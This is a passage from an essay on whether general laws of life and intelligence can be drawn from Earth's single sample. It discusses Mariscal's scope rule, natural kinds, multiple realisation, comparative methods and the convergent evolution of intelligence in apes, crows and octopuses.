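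The last reply is the most convincing, but it depends on knowledge of more than zebras. Every zebra has both eyes and stripes, so the sample gives no reason to generalise from one and not the other. The scientist can tell which feature to generalise from only by knowing about light, natural selection and what eyes are for. A person who knew only about zebras would be as stuck as Cleland says. Biologists are better placed because they can use the rest of science, though it may not tell them enough about every feature.

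### The scope rule

Mariscal proposes addressing the single-sample problem by examining a claim's justification instead of counting the organisms that fit it. A claim is only as general as the least general justification it needs. If one essential premise holds only because of something that happened on Earth, we have no reason to expect the conclusion to hold elsewhere, even if it holds for every organism ever studied.

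Mariscal sorts justifications into six levels, labelled with vowels and running roughly from the most general to the least:

| Level | What the justification rests on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| a | Logic, geometry or probability | A cell's volume grows faster than its surface, which limits its size |
| e | Laws of physics or chemistry | All organisms face the tendency towards disorder |
| i | Principles of evolution | Heredity is digital |
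| o | The initial state of the universe or planet | Cells have membranes of a type that forms in water |
| u | Later accidents of history | Organisms share one genetic code |
| y | Other things that are currently true of the system | Species must keep adapting because their rivals do |

Mariscal counts a claim as part of universal biology if its justification includes principles of evolution (level i) but no contingent facts about Earth's history (level u). A claim justified without principles of evolution may be true everywhere, but it is not distinctively about biology.

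The genetic code and digital heredity show how the rule works. The genetic code maps three-letter sequences of DNA or RNA to the amino acids from which cells build proteins. Apart from minor variations, all known organisms use the same code. In 1968 Francis Crick explained this by common ancestry. Once organisms depended on the code, any change to it would have put the wrong amino acids into many proteins, which would often have been fatal. Mariscal compares such a change to swapping two letters on a keyboard, which garbles every message typed on it.

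Crick's explanation shows why organisms kept the code they had, but not why they had that one. Later research found that the code resists errors better than 99.97% of the alternatives, so it may not be a pure accident. But there are so many possible codes that thousands of others would do equally well, and life could have settled on one of those if it had started differently. In a chapter in *The Impact of Discovering Life Beyond Earth* (2015), edited by Steven Dick, Mariscal concludes that scientists would not be surprised if genetic material from Mars used a different code.

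Digital heredity means that organisms pass on information in discrete units, like letters, rather than as a continuously varying quantity. Mariscal argues for it using the example of copying a poem. If someone photocopies the poem, then photocopies the copy, and so on, specks and blurs build up until nobody can read it. Copying it letter by letter avoids this, because a slightly smudged letter is usually still recognisable and can be written out cleanly. So if life has to pass on information faithfully for an unlimited number of generations, it needs some kind of digital code. Some inheritance on Earth appears to be continuous, so Mariscal interprets the claim as saying that life needs at least one digital process.

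Nearly every known organism has digital heredity and uses the same genetic code, so counting cases supports both generalizations equally. But the explanation for the shared code depends on an event in the history of life on Earth, while the argument for digital heredity would be the same on any planet. That is a good reason to expect digital heredity to be more widespread than our genetic code, even though both observations come from the same single sample.

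The rule is harder to apply to messier claims. One of Mariscal's test cases is the Red Queen hypothesis, which the biologist Leigh Van Valen proposed in 1973 to explain why old lineages seem no safer from extinction than young ones. Under this hypothesis, each lineage has to keep adapting because its competitors do. Fossil studies have given mixed results, and some suggest that physical causes of extinction matter more. Mariscal provisionally accepts the hypothesis as part of universal biology because it requires competitors but no particular ones. Yet its dependence on other species belongs to level y, at the bottom of the table. The levels are therefore not a strict ranking, and Mariscal admits that they may not nest neatly. In practice, the main test is whether a justification relies on something that merely happened to be true on Earth.

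### Hidden local assumptions

Cleland can answer that people may misjudge which explanations are free of local accidents, because an assumption that has held in every case studied is easy to overlook. The photocopy argument, for example, assumes that life must preserve information over an unlimited number of generations. That seems reasonable, but all the life anyone has seen does this.

Cleland's doubts extend to evolution, on which Mariscal's whole account relies. According to Mariscal, Cleland argues that early microbes exchanged genes so freely that competition must have developed later, and that Darwinian evolution therefore cannot be part of the definition of life. Mariscal replies that this idea of Darwinian evolution is unusually narrow. Most biologists accept that evolution does not require competition, and they have revised many of Darwin's other ideas too. If so, the early exchange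 of genes is not evidence against more general evolutionary principles.

Mariscal answers that the broader worry is a matter of ordinary fallibility. Scientists in every field sometimes misunderstand why something is true. Those who study universal biology may do so more often, but the 2015 chapter treats this as a difference of degree, not of kind. Mariscal also puts some of the burden on the sceptic. For example, large predators are few compared with the plants and other producers at the bottom of the food chain because of the way energy moves up the chain. A sceptic who thinks this is only a local fact about Earth would have to explain every instance by local conditions, without relying on thermodynamics or evolution.

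Mariscal seems right that there is no special barrier here, but the difference in degree could be large. Chemists can discover that sulfur is an exception by melting different forms of it. A biologist who has mistaken a local fact for a universal one has no second tree of life to compare with ours, although traits that evolved repeatedly on Earth can provide some evidence. The risk also grows with the number of premises. If an explanation needs five, and each has an independent 90% chance of being free of local accidents, the chance that all five are is only about 59%. An explanation that needs little more than geometry therefore deserves more trust than a long story about selection pressures, even if neither seems to mention Earth.

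### The three standing examples

Mariscal was writing about life, but one can apply the same rule to claims about intelligence.

The single-sample problem does not undermine the claim that a machine can match human intelligence, because that claim is only about what is possible. Richard Price, who wrote an appendix to Thomas Bayes's essay on probability, thought that the first trial of anything shows only what may happen, not what regularly happens. That is enough for a claim about possibility, so it doesn't matter whether humans are typical. An actual case is also better support than mere consistency with the laws of physics. Gyenis points out that quantum mechanics gives a sleeping person a very small chance of levitating two seconds later, so many things are "physically possible" that nobody should expect. The further step from humans to machines has to rest mainly on physics and the theory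 of computation, so accidents in the history of life should not limit its scope.

The scope of the world-model claim, that versatile agents carry a predictive model of their environment, depends on its justification. If the evidence is that the animals studied so far seem to make predictions, the claim might hold only for animals on Earth, because common ancestry might explain the pattern. The proof in *General agents contain world models* has no premise about animals or evolution, so it belongs at level a and covers any agent that satisfies its conditions. Finding another animal that makes predictions would not strengthen the proof. Animals are relevant only to whether real agents satisfy those conditions.

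The organism claim is that general intelligence requires life. The fact that every intelligent system before computers was alive is weak evidence for it, because evolution was the only process that had produced such systems, and evolution works on living things. We would see the same pattern even if intelligence didn't require life. Roli and colleagues argue instead from what they think organisms can do and algorithms cannot. Their premises are not about Earth's history, so if they are true, the claim could hold everywhere. Neither the scope rule nor the number of intelligent animals settles whether the premises are true.

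## Whether intelligence is a kind that general laws can hold of

One sample of bismuth is enough to determine the melting point of all bismuth because samples of an element are alike in their physical properties. Similarly, whether anything about all intelligent systems can be learned from a few animals depends on how alike intelligent systems are and why. Members of a group may share a great deal or almost nothing beyond the traits that define it.

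### Groupings that support induction

Finding that one piece of copper conducts electricity is evidence that all copper does, but finding that one man in a room is a third son is no evidence that the other men are. The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed how hard it is to say what makes the difference. He invented the word "grue" for anything that is green and examined before some future date, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But the first generalisation implies that emeralds first examined after that date will be green, and the second implies that they will be blue.

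The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* explains why "grue" can't be ruled out just because its definition mentions a date. Suppose "bleen" applies to things examined before the date if they are blue, and to everything else if they are green. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as basic words would need a date to define "green". Goodman's own answer was that people have relied on "green" in many past generalisations, but not on "grue". That is little help with intelligence. People have generalised about intelligent beings for centuries, but nearly always about humans and other animals, so this history doesn't indicate whether the generalisations hold for other kinds of intelligent beings.

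A clearly defined category may still not support general laws. In *Is Emotion a Natural Kind?*, Griffiths uses "natural kind" for a category whose samples allow reliable extrapolation to the whole category. "Superlunary object" is precisely defined as anything beyond the moon's orbit, but astronomers since Galileo have not expected such objects to share a nature. Similarly, vitamins are a varied group of chemicals that humans need but cannot make, or can make only in favourable conditions, and Griffiths thinks it makes no sense to investigate the nature of vitamins in general. "Intelligent system" could turn out to be such a category, even if everyone agreed on what it meant.

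A category can also support induction about some features and not others. Griffiths points out that "domestic pet" is useless for studying anatomy but might be useful in a theory of domestication. Intelligence might likewise support generalisations about what intelligent systems can do but none about how they are built, so there may be no single answer to whether general laws can hold of it.

### Shared history and shared function

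Samples of an element are alike because of their internal structure, whenever and wherever they occur. Millikan (1999), in *Historical Kinds and the "Special Sciences"*, contrasts kinds like these with historical kinds, whose members are alike because of how they are related. Typically they are copies of one another or of the same model, and the same surroundings have shaped them. Biological species are the standard case, but Millikan also uses the 1969 Plymouth Valiant. The cars were made to one plan on the same or similar machines, so someone who knew a few of them could predict that the fenders of an ungaraged Valiant would rust out long before its body did. Generalisations about historical kinds usually have exceptions. Cats have tails, for example, but Manx cats do not.

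Copying is a strong reason to expect two things to be alike because it applies even to features nobody has examined. In *Reply to Boyd on "Historical Kinds and the 'Special Sciences'"*, Millikan notes that one can know why a photocopy resembles the original without knowing what is on either. But copying gives no reason to expect a page from somewhere else to resemble them. Common descent is likewise a good reason to expect a newly discovered mammal to resemble known mammals in hundreds of ways, but it gives no reason to expect an unrelated creature to resemble them.

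Members of a functional kind are alike in what they do, regardless of their material or origin. They need to share only what that function requires. A clock, for example, needs a process that advances at a known rate and a way to read how far it has gone, but it doesn't need gears, a face or a tick.

The working definition refers only to reaching goals across varied environments, so it makes "intelligent system" a functional kind. But the living cases also belong to a historical kind, so they may all share a feature because they inherited it from a common ancestor, not because intelligence requires it.

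Millikan doubts that there could be one empirical science of minds in general. If a mental state is defined by its causes and effects, then anything in that state has them by definition, and nobody needs to examine a mind to discover this. Beyond the definition, Millikan sees no common reason for unrelated minds to be alike. Human, Martian and robot psychology would therefore be separate sciences, unless someone had copied the robots' design from humans or Martians. That exception could matter for language models, which may belong partly to our own historical kind because they are loosely modeled on neurons and trained on human writing.

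One of Millikan's examples shows how easily a definition can be mistaken for a discovery. The philosopher David Papineau remarked that every hot water heater has a thermostat, though thermostats vary in construction. Millikan recalls two heaters without thermostats, a tank built over a coal furnace and a black plastic container that heats water in the sun. Someone could reply that these aren't really hot water heaters, but that would make having a thermostat part of the definition.

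Still, a law that follows from a definition can be surprising and useful. The proof of the world-model claim is an example, since few people would have guessed from its conditions that a versatile agent must have a predictive model of its environment. Millikan's argument gives a reason to doubt that we can find such laws by studying a few minds and extrapolating, but it doesn't show that no such laws exist.

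### What a functional grouping costs

Biologists distinguish homologies, which are likenesses inherited from a common ancestor, from analogies, which arise when natural selection fits unrelated structures to the same task. Griffiths argues that homologies are "deep" and analogies "shallow". Bat wings and bird wings have similar aerodynamic properties, but their internal structures are very different because the two groups acquired flight separately. A chimpanzee's threat display looks very unlike an angry human face, but the two turn out to be versions of the same thing when researchers identify which muscles move and in what order.

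Griffiths makes the same comparison for fear. A widely accepted account of how the human brain processes fear is based mainly on research on rats, which is reasonable because rats and humans inherited the relevant mechanisms from a common ancestor. Fear also helps an octopus deal with danger, but if it evolved separately, its mechanisms may be quite different. Someone who studied rats could therefore predict that a frightened octopus would avoid a threat, but would have much less reason to predict the computations that led it to do so.

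A wider grouping covers more cases but supports fewer claims that hold for all of them. "Animals with fear of the mammalian sort" leaves out octopuses and supports detailed claims about brain circuits. "Anything that detects and avoids danger" includes octopuses and could include a robot, but supports few claims beyond those about danger and avoidance. "Intelligent system" is broader still. Griffiths grants that functional groupings may support useful ecological generalisations, and objects only to using them to study mechanisms. Wide groupings are therefore least useful for claims about how intelligent systems work inside, which are often the claims people want to make from studying brains.

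### One function, many materials

Philosophers have argued since the 1960s about whether a mind needs a particular kind of body. They first disputed whether each type of mental state, such as pain, is identical to a type of brain state. Putnam, in *The Nature of Mental States*, proposed that pain is instead a functional state of a whole organism. On this view, pain is roughly whatever internal state tends to result from injury and to make a creature cry out, protect the injured part and seek relief.

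The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* sets out the argument that pain is not identical to any one physical state. Mammals, birds, reptiles and octopuses all seem able to feel pain, but their nervous systems differ so much that there is probably no physical state they all share whenever they are in pain. If so, this example alone would refute the theory that every type of mental state is a type of brain state. The thesis that different physical systems can have the same mental state is called multiple realisability, and actual instances of it are called multiple realisation.

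Jerry Fodor extended the argument to the sciences in 1974. He held that psychology can have its own laws even if the physical mechanisms behind them vary from case to case. Any two things, however physically different, share countless properties, and Fodor saw no reason why some of these should not support laws. On this view, general laws of intelligence could hold for humans, Martians and robots alike, which Millikan denies.

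Lawrence Shapiro replied in 2000 that two devices count as different realisations only if they differ in the properties that enable them to perform their function. A steel corkscrew and an aluminium one of the same design are not different realisations, because the choice of metal makes no difference to how they pull a cork. When devices do differ in these properties, Shapiro argued, there is little to be gained from grouping them together, because few laws will be true of both, and those few will be "numbingly dull", such as that every mousetrap can catch mice.

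The flight example suggests that this dilemma is less damaging to general laws than it seems. Birds and aeroplanes differ in their materials and in how they propel themselves, yet the relation between a wing's shape and its lift holds for both and is far from dull. Shapiro could answer that the two wings produce lift in the same way, and so are like the steel and aluminium corkscrews. But an extrapolation from one to the other succeeds if they share the properties that produce the effect, whether or not this counts as multiple realisation.

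Shapiro and Thomas Polger later developed a stricter test. According to Polger and Shapiro, in *The Multiple Realization Book*, two things are different realisations of one kind if they meet four conditions:

1. One science or model puts them in the same kind.
2. Another puts them in different kinds.
3. The factors that separate them are among those that qualify them for the shared kind.
4. The differences are distinct from ordinary variation within that kind.

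An experiment on ferrets shows how demanding such a test can be. Researchers redirected nerve fibres in embryos so that signals from the eyes went to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing. The ferrets could see, so two different structures seemed to perform the same function. But they saw less well than normal ferrets, and Shapiro argued that the differences in their brains explained only the differences in their sight. After reviewing evidence from the brain's ability to reorganise itself, convergent evolution and AI, Polger and Shapiro concluded that the case for widespread multiple realisation is much weaker than philosophers had supposed.

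In reply, Kenneth Aizawa defends multiple realisation by pointing out that one difference can compensate for another and leave the overall result the same. A longer wire, for instance, can have the same electrical resistance as a shorter one if it is also thicker. Carrie Figdor defends it by citing brain-imaging studies in which different areas are active in different people doing the same task, or even in one person doing it twice.

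Another argument against multiple realisation is that neuroscientific findings in one species apply so well to others. John Bickle notes that flies, sea slugs and mice all use the same molecular pathway to turn short-term memories into long-term ones. He expects more such findings because evolution rarely changes molecules that many cell activities depend on. This explains well why distantly related animals share the pathway, but it makes the pathway a homology, a trait inherited from a common ancestor. It is therefore a reason to expect the same molecules in other animals, but not in machines or in life with a separate origin.

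If multiple realisation is common, facts about neurons and brain anatomy are poor evidence about intelligence in general. More abstract facts, such as how memory and planning depend on each other, might still carry over. Shapiro has defended an opposing view, the mental constraint thesis, which Polger and Shapiro describe in *Evidence and Modality* as the view that there are strong constraints on what can realise psychological states. If that is right, brains are better evidence, because a system with a mind like ours would probably have to resemble a brain in important ways. Even this would not show that every intelligent system is brain-like, because a system might reach many different goals without having a mind much like ours.

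Polger and Shapiro also insist that claims about what *could* realise a mind need evidence as much as claims about what does, and that imagined robots and Martians are not enough. That is a fair demand, but the possibility claim doesn't depend on multiple realisation in their strict sense, because a machine could do everything a person can do without being in the same psychological states. Their assessment of AI dates from 2016, before there were systems that could converse and write software. They might still deny that such systems share psychological states with humans, because the systems' abilities are uneven.

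### Laws and accidents of evolution

In 1995 the philosopher John Beatty argued that biology has no laws of its own. A generalisation about living things may follow from mathematics, physics or chemistry. If it is distinctively biological, Beatty held, it describes an outcome of evolution that could have been different, so it is not a law of nature. One of Beatty's examples, repeated in Reutlinger's *Natural Law and Universality in the Philosophy of Biology* (2014), is that organisms that use oxygen break down carbohydrates through a series of reactions that includes the Krebs cycle. This is true only because conditions on Earth led to the evolution of organisms that work this way.

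By the same reasoning, "intelligent animals have neurons" describes what evolution happened to produce. Beatty's thesis is about whether generalisations are laws, but it raises the same concern as Mariscal's rule that a claim applies only as widely as its least general justification.

Reutlinger accepts that biological generalisations depend on special conditions but thinks critics exaggerate the importance of this. Such generalisations can still explain and predict events, guide interventions and support conclusions about what would have happened otherwise. This dependence is also not unique to biology. Reutlinger also denies that biological generalisations are true only on Earth. Bergmann's rule, for example, is that within a species of warm-blooded vertebrate, the races in colder climates tend to be larger. If Mars has no warm-blooded vertebrates, the rule is not false there, because it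 has nothing to apply to.

This is a good defence of biology as a science, but it doesn't help much with extrapolation to unfamiliar minds. If a rule covers only warm-blooded vertebrates, we can't use it to predict what Martians of any other kind would be like.

Waters (1998) draws a more useful distinction in *Causal Regularities in the Biological World of Contingent Distributions*, between two kinds of claim that biologists often make in one sentence. A textbook may state that the major arteries have a thick elastic layer that lets them expand when blood enters. This combines a claim about distribution, that major arteries contain a lot of elastin (a stretchy protein), with a causal regularity, that vessels with a lot of elastin expand when the pressure inside them rises. Evolution could have made arteries from something else, but vessels rich in elastin would still expand under pressure.

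Many findings about brains split in the same way. Animals as different as flies and mice share a particular memory pathway, which is a fact about distribution and depends on their ancestry. Disabling a certain protein in that pathway prevents long-term memories from forming. This is a causal regularity, and it should hold in any creature whose cells work like theirs, including one on another planet. To apply it to a new creature, though, someone would first have to find out whether its cells do work like theirs.

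### Checking whether the target works the same way

In *Across the Boundaries* (2008), the philosopher Daniel Steel discussed a problem he called the extrapolator's circle. Researchers often study a mechanism in a model, such as a rat, to learn about a target they cannot experiment on as freely, such as humans. The inference is sound only if the mechanism works similarly in both. But if researchers already know enough about the target to be sure of that, they seem not to need the model.

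Steel answered that a partial comparison can be enough. Researchers first work out the mechanism in the model, stage by stage. They then compare the model with the target only at the stages where the two are likely to differ in ways that would affect the outcome. If any important difference at an early stage would show up at a later stage, they can check only the later one.

Steel's main example was aflatoxin, a poison from mould that readily causes liver cancer in rats but not in mice. It would be unethical to feed people aflatoxin to find out which animal is the better guide to humans, but researchers can study how human liver tissue processes it. The liver converts aflatoxin into a form that damages DNA, and mice are much better than rats at neutralising that form. Humans are more like rats in this respect, so the results from rats are the better guide. Researchers can reach this conclusion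 without tracing every step from the poison to a tumour.

The method works because researchers have good reason to leave most stages unchecked. Rats, mice and humans are all mammals, and biologists know from many other comparisons which parts of mammalian metabolism tend to vary. Griffiths argues that inferences from homology, which move from shared ancestry to shared mechanism, sometimes fail but are reliable enough to build a science on. Without common ancestry or copying, any stage might differ or have no counterpart at all.

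Engineers can sometimes compare an existing machine with a brain by examining the machine's parts and changing them to see what happens. If a machine exists only as a detailed design, they can compare the design with a brain, and they have more reason to trust the result if the designers copied the brain at the relevant stages. A machine that nobody has designed has no stages to examine, and nobody knows where it would be most likely to differ from a brain.

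Steel's method also needs a particular target, and a claim about every possible intelligent system doesn't have one. Someone could instead make a conditional claim, such as that any system which stores memories in a certain way will lose them in certain circumstances. Studies of animals can support that claim, but they cannot show that every intelligent system stores memories that way. Extending the claim to all intelligent systems would require an argument that no system could reach varied goals without storing memories that way.

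## Repeated evolution of intelligence as a set of natural experiments

Distantly related species are more useful than close relatives for supporting claims about intelligence in general, whereas rats are useful guides to the human liver because they are fairly closely related to humans. If several lineages became intelligent separately, each is something like a fresh run of the same experiment, and a feature that appears in every run is less likely to be an accident of one of them. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of separate runs, which is far smaller than the number of intelligent species.

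### Related species are not separate data points

Biologists often test a general claim by comparing many species. They might plot brain size against body size for eight species and check whether the two rise together. In *Phylogenies and the Comparative Method*, Felsenstein (1985) pointed out that ordinary statistical tests treat the eight species as independent. If they are four pairs of close relatives, the two members of each pair are alike mainly because they were a single species until recently, so the data provide little more information than four independent points. In Felsenstein's worst case, 40 species fall into two groups of 20 close relatives and provide about as much information as three independent points.

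Choosing the species at random doesn't solve the problem. Suppose two ancestral species each gave rise to 100 nearly identical descendants. A random sample of 50 of these descendants would still, in effect, contain only two species.

A standard statistical formula gives a rough idea of how much information is lost. Suppose there are n species, and the correlation between any two of them is r. For estimating an average, they are worth

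n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

independent species. If r is 0.5, then 36 species are worth 36/18.5, or about two. Adding more species hardly helps, because the result can never exceed 1/r, which here is exactly two. The figure of 0.5 is invented for this example, and real species are not all equally related. With an r of 0.1, the same 36 species would be worth eight.

Felsenstein also proposed a remedy, which is to compare the differences between related species instead of the species themselves. *Revisiting a Key Innovation in Evolutionary Biology* (Huey, Garland and Turelli, 2019) credits this method with revolutionising the comparison of species. Subtracting one sister species' brain size from the other's cancels out whatever both inherited and leaves only the changes since they split. The researcher scales this difference by the amount of change expected over that time, replaces the pair with an estimate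 of their ancestor, and repeats the process further down the family tree. Eight species yield seven independent differences. If the species with the larger brain in each pair usually has the larger body too, brain and body size have probably evolved together. The method requires a reliable family tree and a model of how the features change over time.

This method works only for features that vary, because if every species has a feature, all the differences are zero. Biologists can use it to test whether species with larger brains have better self-control, but not whether intelligence requires neurons, because every animal in the comparison has neurons.

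### Self-control in 36 species

In 2014 Evan MacLean and colleagues published such a comparison, covering 567 animals from 36 species. *The comparative science of "self-control"* (Beran, 2015) describes the two tasks. One was a moved-food test like the one elephants did badly on, and searching the old place counted as an error. In the other, an animal learned to get food out of an opaque cylinder by reaching around to the side, and then faced a transparent one. It made an error if it reached straight for the visible food and hit the cylinder wall.

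In regressions that accounted for how closely the species were related, MacLean and colleagues found that absolute brain volume was the best predictor of success and that social group size was not a strong predictor. At first sight, this suggests a general law that larger brains bring more self-control.

The tasks may not measure self-control as psychologists often define it, which is giving up a small reward now for a larger one later. Reaching around a cylinder only requires an animal to hold back a movement. Beran praised the size of the comparison but did not think it explained how self-control evolved.

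It is also unclear how widely the pattern holds. *Self-control has a social role in primates*, a later reanalysis, found that monkeys and apes were the only group to beat chance on the moved-food task, and that brain size predicted scores on it only among them. MacLean and colleagues' results do show a link between brain size and scores outside the primates on the cylinder task, but the study included very few birds, as *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation* notes.

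*Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* (Kabadayi, Taylor and colleagues, 2016) reports results from giving the cylinder task to more birds. These three members of the crow family did as well as great apes. Chappell (2016), in *Bird brains*, points out that larger-brained birds did better than smaller-brained ones, but that birds also equalled primates with much larger brains. Onur Güntürkün, a neuroscientist quoted in Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025), compares a bird brain of about 10 grams with a chimpanzee brain of about 400 grams.

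Brain size may predict performance within birds and within primates, but a rule fitted to primates would badly underestimate crows. Correcting for ancestry keeps researchers from counting the same evolutionary change many times, but it cannot guarantee that a relationship will be the same in a branch they have barely sampled, and machines differ from primates much more than crows do.

### Apes, crows and octopuses

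Similar abilities in distant relatives are evidence of convergent evolution, in which separate lineages evolve a trait that their common ancestor lacked. The last common ancestor of apes and crows was a lizard-like animal that lived about 320 million years ago. *Fighting human hubris* (Hoffmann, 2023), drawing on the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, dates the last common ancestor of humans and octopuses to about 600 million years ago and suggests that it resembled a small, flattened worm. This worm very likely could not use tools or solve puzzles, so octopuses and vertebrates probably evolved such abilities separately.

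According to Hoffmann, octopuses in the laboratory can learn simple mazes and unscrew jars to get food, but they learn slowly. In one experiment, each octopus had to send an arm through a transparent maze and out of the water, where the arm's chemical sensors could no longer guide it. Most of the octopuses steered the arm by sight, so the brain can direct the arms even though much of the nervous system is in them.

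Some of the best evidence comes from what octopuses do without training. Some captive octopuses have put out bright lights by squirting water at them. Others carry coconut shell halves across the seabed and later assemble them into a shelter, although carrying the halves forces them to walk awkwardly and gives them no protection on the way.

Octopuses are also a useful case because their lives are so unlike those of apes and crows. In 1983 the psychologist John Staddon reasoned that small, short-lived animals gain little from learning because they have little time to use what they learn. Octopuses usually live less than five years and get little or no care from their parents. A long life and parental care may help intelligence evolve, but neither seems necessary for the level of intelligence octopuses have.

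### How bird and mammal forebrains develop

Crows and apes could have similar abilities because they inherited the same brain circuits from that lizard-like ancestor. For much of the twentieth century, anatomists assumed that birds acted mostly on reflex, because birds have nothing that looks like the neocortex, the six-layered outer sheet of a mammal's brain. In the 1960s Harvey Karten traced the connections in bird brains and found that one region, the dorsal ventricular ridge, contained circuits much like those of the neocortex. He concluded that birds and mammals had both inherited these circuits. Luis Puelles later compared embryos and concluded that they had not, because the ridge and the neocortex grow from different parts of the pallium, a forebrain region that all vertebrates have.

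Quanta Magazine reports that the dispute lasted for decades, with one camp comparing adult brains and the other comparing embryos. In February 2025, the journal *Science* published two studies that compared both.

In *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, Rueda-Alaña, García-Moreno and colleagues (2025) worked out when neurons formed in chicks, geckos and mice, which genes were active in them and where they ended up. The finished circuits were similar, but their neurons had formed at different times and in different regions of the brain. In Stockholm University's *Birds and mammals build advanced brain circuits using different developmental mechanisms* (2025), Marco Grillo, one of the researchers, compared the circuits to the wings of birds and bats.

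Zaremba, Fallahshahroudi and colleagues (2025) catalogued the cell types of the chicken pallium in *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds*. They compared these with those of mice and lizards, and they too found similar circuits made of different kinds of neuron. They also found that neurons from different parts of a bird embryo can mature into the same type, which biologists had not expected. This makes it riskier to infer separate evolution from embryonic position alone, as Puelles did, though the new studies have other evidence of separate evolution.

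Some of the components do seem to be inherited. Both groups found that inhibitory neurons, which quieten other neurons, are much the same in birds and mammals. In a third study, Nikolai Hecker, Niklas Kempynck and colleagues used deep learning to compare the stretches of DNA that control which genes are active in brain cells. They found that mice, chickens and humans share some of the stretches that influence the neocortex or its counterpart in birds.

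Experts still disagree about whether Puelles or Karten was right. Quanta Magazine quotes one who favours Puelles, one who leans towards Karten, and García-Moreno, who thinks both were right. *Divergent structural trajectories for pallial regionalization within reptiles reveal conserved evolutionary blueprints*, a 2026 study, describes a long-standing debate over how regions of the pallium correspond across vertebrates. The findings best fit the view that birds and mammals evolved similar circuits separately, from partly shared components. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues call convergence likely, not certain. They studied sensory circuits in chicks and mice, so applying their results to planning in crows and apes requires a further inference.

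### What every case inherited

The number of independent cases depends on the feature in question. Two lineages can be separate cases of problem-solving but a single case of having neurons.

| Feature | Animals that share it | Separate origins |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic code | All known life, with minor variations | One |
| Neurons | Apes, crows and octopuses | Probably one |
| Inhibitory neurons of the forebrain | Mammals and birds | Probably one |
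| Sensory circuits of the forebrain | Mammals and birds | Probably two |
| Flexible problem-solving | Apes, crows and octopuses | Probably three or more |
| Language and cumulative technology | Humans | One |

The ancestor of all three lineages may have had neurons by luck. Suppose life produces animals with neurons on only one planet in a million, but once it does, there is a 90% chance that several of their lineages become good at solving problems. Clever animals would then be extremely rare in the universe, but a planet that had them would probably have several kinds, as Earth does. Repeated evolution after an event is evidence about what tends to follow the event, but not about how probable the event was.

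Lineages can also share genes that make the same outcome more likely. *Replaying the tape of life in the twenty-first century* (Orgogozo, 2015) reports a survey of animals, plants and yeasts in which similar traits had often evolved through independent mutations in the same genes. Perhaps few genes could produce the trait in any organism. Or perhaps these organisms inherited a genetic toolkit that made one route to the trait easy, and life with a different toolkit would have evolved something else.

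Convergence is no help at all with the organism claim, because every repetition is another living animal.

### Gould and Conway Morris

In *Wonderful Life* (1989), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined rewinding the "tape of life" to the distant past, erasing everything since, and letting it run again. He was thinking of the animals of the Burgess Shale, a Canadian fossil bed more than 500 million years old. Many looked very unlike modern animals, and Gould thought no biologist alive at the time could have predicted which would survive. If chance picks ten survivors from 100 designs, there are more than 17 trillion possible sets of survivors, and each could lead to a different history. *Convergence and parallelism in the evolution of plant metabolism* quotes a passage in which Gould doubted that anything like *Homo sapiens* would evolve again.

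Simon Conway Morris made his name studying the same fossils, according to *Natural History* magazine, but became the leading champion of the opposite view. In *Evolution*, Conway Morris (2010) calls evolution "remarkably predictable" and treats convergence as ubiquitous. *Convergent TP53 loss and evolvability in cancer* summarises this position as the claim that evolution, if rerun, would again end with a dominant species like ours.

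Each side has good examples. Ichthyosaurs, dolphins and penguins all evolved flippers, and bats, birds and insects all evolved flight. As a counterexample, Chandru, Potiszil and Jia (2024), in *Alternative Pathways in Astrobiology*, cite Gould's example of kangaroos, which hop and raise their young in a pouch, unlike the large plant-eaters of other continents. They think that only data from extraterrestrial life could settle the dispute.

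Part of the disagreement is about how much detail has to repeat. Powell and Mariscal (2015), in *Convergent evolution as natural experiment*, point out that Gould never denied that physical laws limit the general forms of organisms. Gould would probably have accepted that fast swimmers anywhere tend to be streamlined, but not that they would resemble dolphins in other ways. Laboratory results also depend on the level of detail. Blount, Lenski and Losos (2018), in *Contingency and determinism in evolution*, conclude that repeated outcomes are common when compared by gene rather than by mutation. Someone can therefore agree with Conway Morris that problem-solving animals would evolve again and with Gould that nothing like a human would.

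### Two kinds of repetition

Powell and Mariscal distinguish two kinds of repetition. In "Gouldian repetition", natural selection repeatedly acts on developmental machinery that the lineages inherited and that could easily have been different. They call all other repetition "true convergence". Only true convergence is evidence that an outcome would recur in a very different history of life.

Similar forms of Caribbean *Anolis* lizards have evolved separately on different islands to suit similar habitats, and some writers have treated this as a natural experiment that counts against Gould. Powell and Mariscal reply that the sea separated the lizards but did not change how their bodies develop, so evolution on every island began with almost the same animal. Likewise, stickleback fish in isolated lakes have repeatedly lost their pelvic armour through genetic changes that switched off the same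 gene in each population.

Even many repetitions can be weak evidence that a trait would evolve again in a different history of life. Flowers adapted to pollination by beetles have evolved more than 20 times, and insects and spiders have come to resemble ants more than 70 times, but these traits require beetles and ants, which might never evolve in another history. Vessels for carrying water have evolved less often, but the physics of moving water is the same everywhere, so Powell and Mariscal expect them to be much more widespread. They judge a repetition by how specific the shared trait is, how independently it arose and how common the conditions for it are likely to be.

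Eyes do well on all three counts. Camera-type eyes, with a lens and a light-sensitive surface, evolved separately in vertebrates and molluscs, and even some single-celled organisms have something similar. A gene called *Pax-6* triggers eye development in animals as different as insects and vertebrates, which might suggest Gouldian repetition. But the gene does not determine the arrangement of lens and retina that makes the eyes alike, so Powell and Mariscal argue that sharing it does not make them a single case. Inherited machinery undermines independence only if it helps to explain the specific resemblance.

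By this test, birds and mammals are a mixed case. Their forebrain circuits resemble each other in some detail, but their shared inhibitory neurons and regulatory DNA might have biased both towards the same arrangement. Octopus intelligence evolved much more independently, but octopus brains don't correspond part by part to ours, so octopuses resemble us mostly in what they can do. The more independent a case of intelligence is, the vaguer the resemblance seems to be, as one would expect if intelligence were a functional kind.

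Critics of convergence also point to cases where evolution did not repeat itself. About 70 lineages with simple eyespots, for example, never evolved an eye with a distinct lens. Powell and Mariscal reply that Gould's thesis was about whether an outcome would recur at all, so a few true convergences can count against it even if most lineages never converge. That is a fair reply to Gould, but the failures still matter for estimating how likely a given lineage is to become intelligent, since most animal lineages have had as long as ours to do so and have not.

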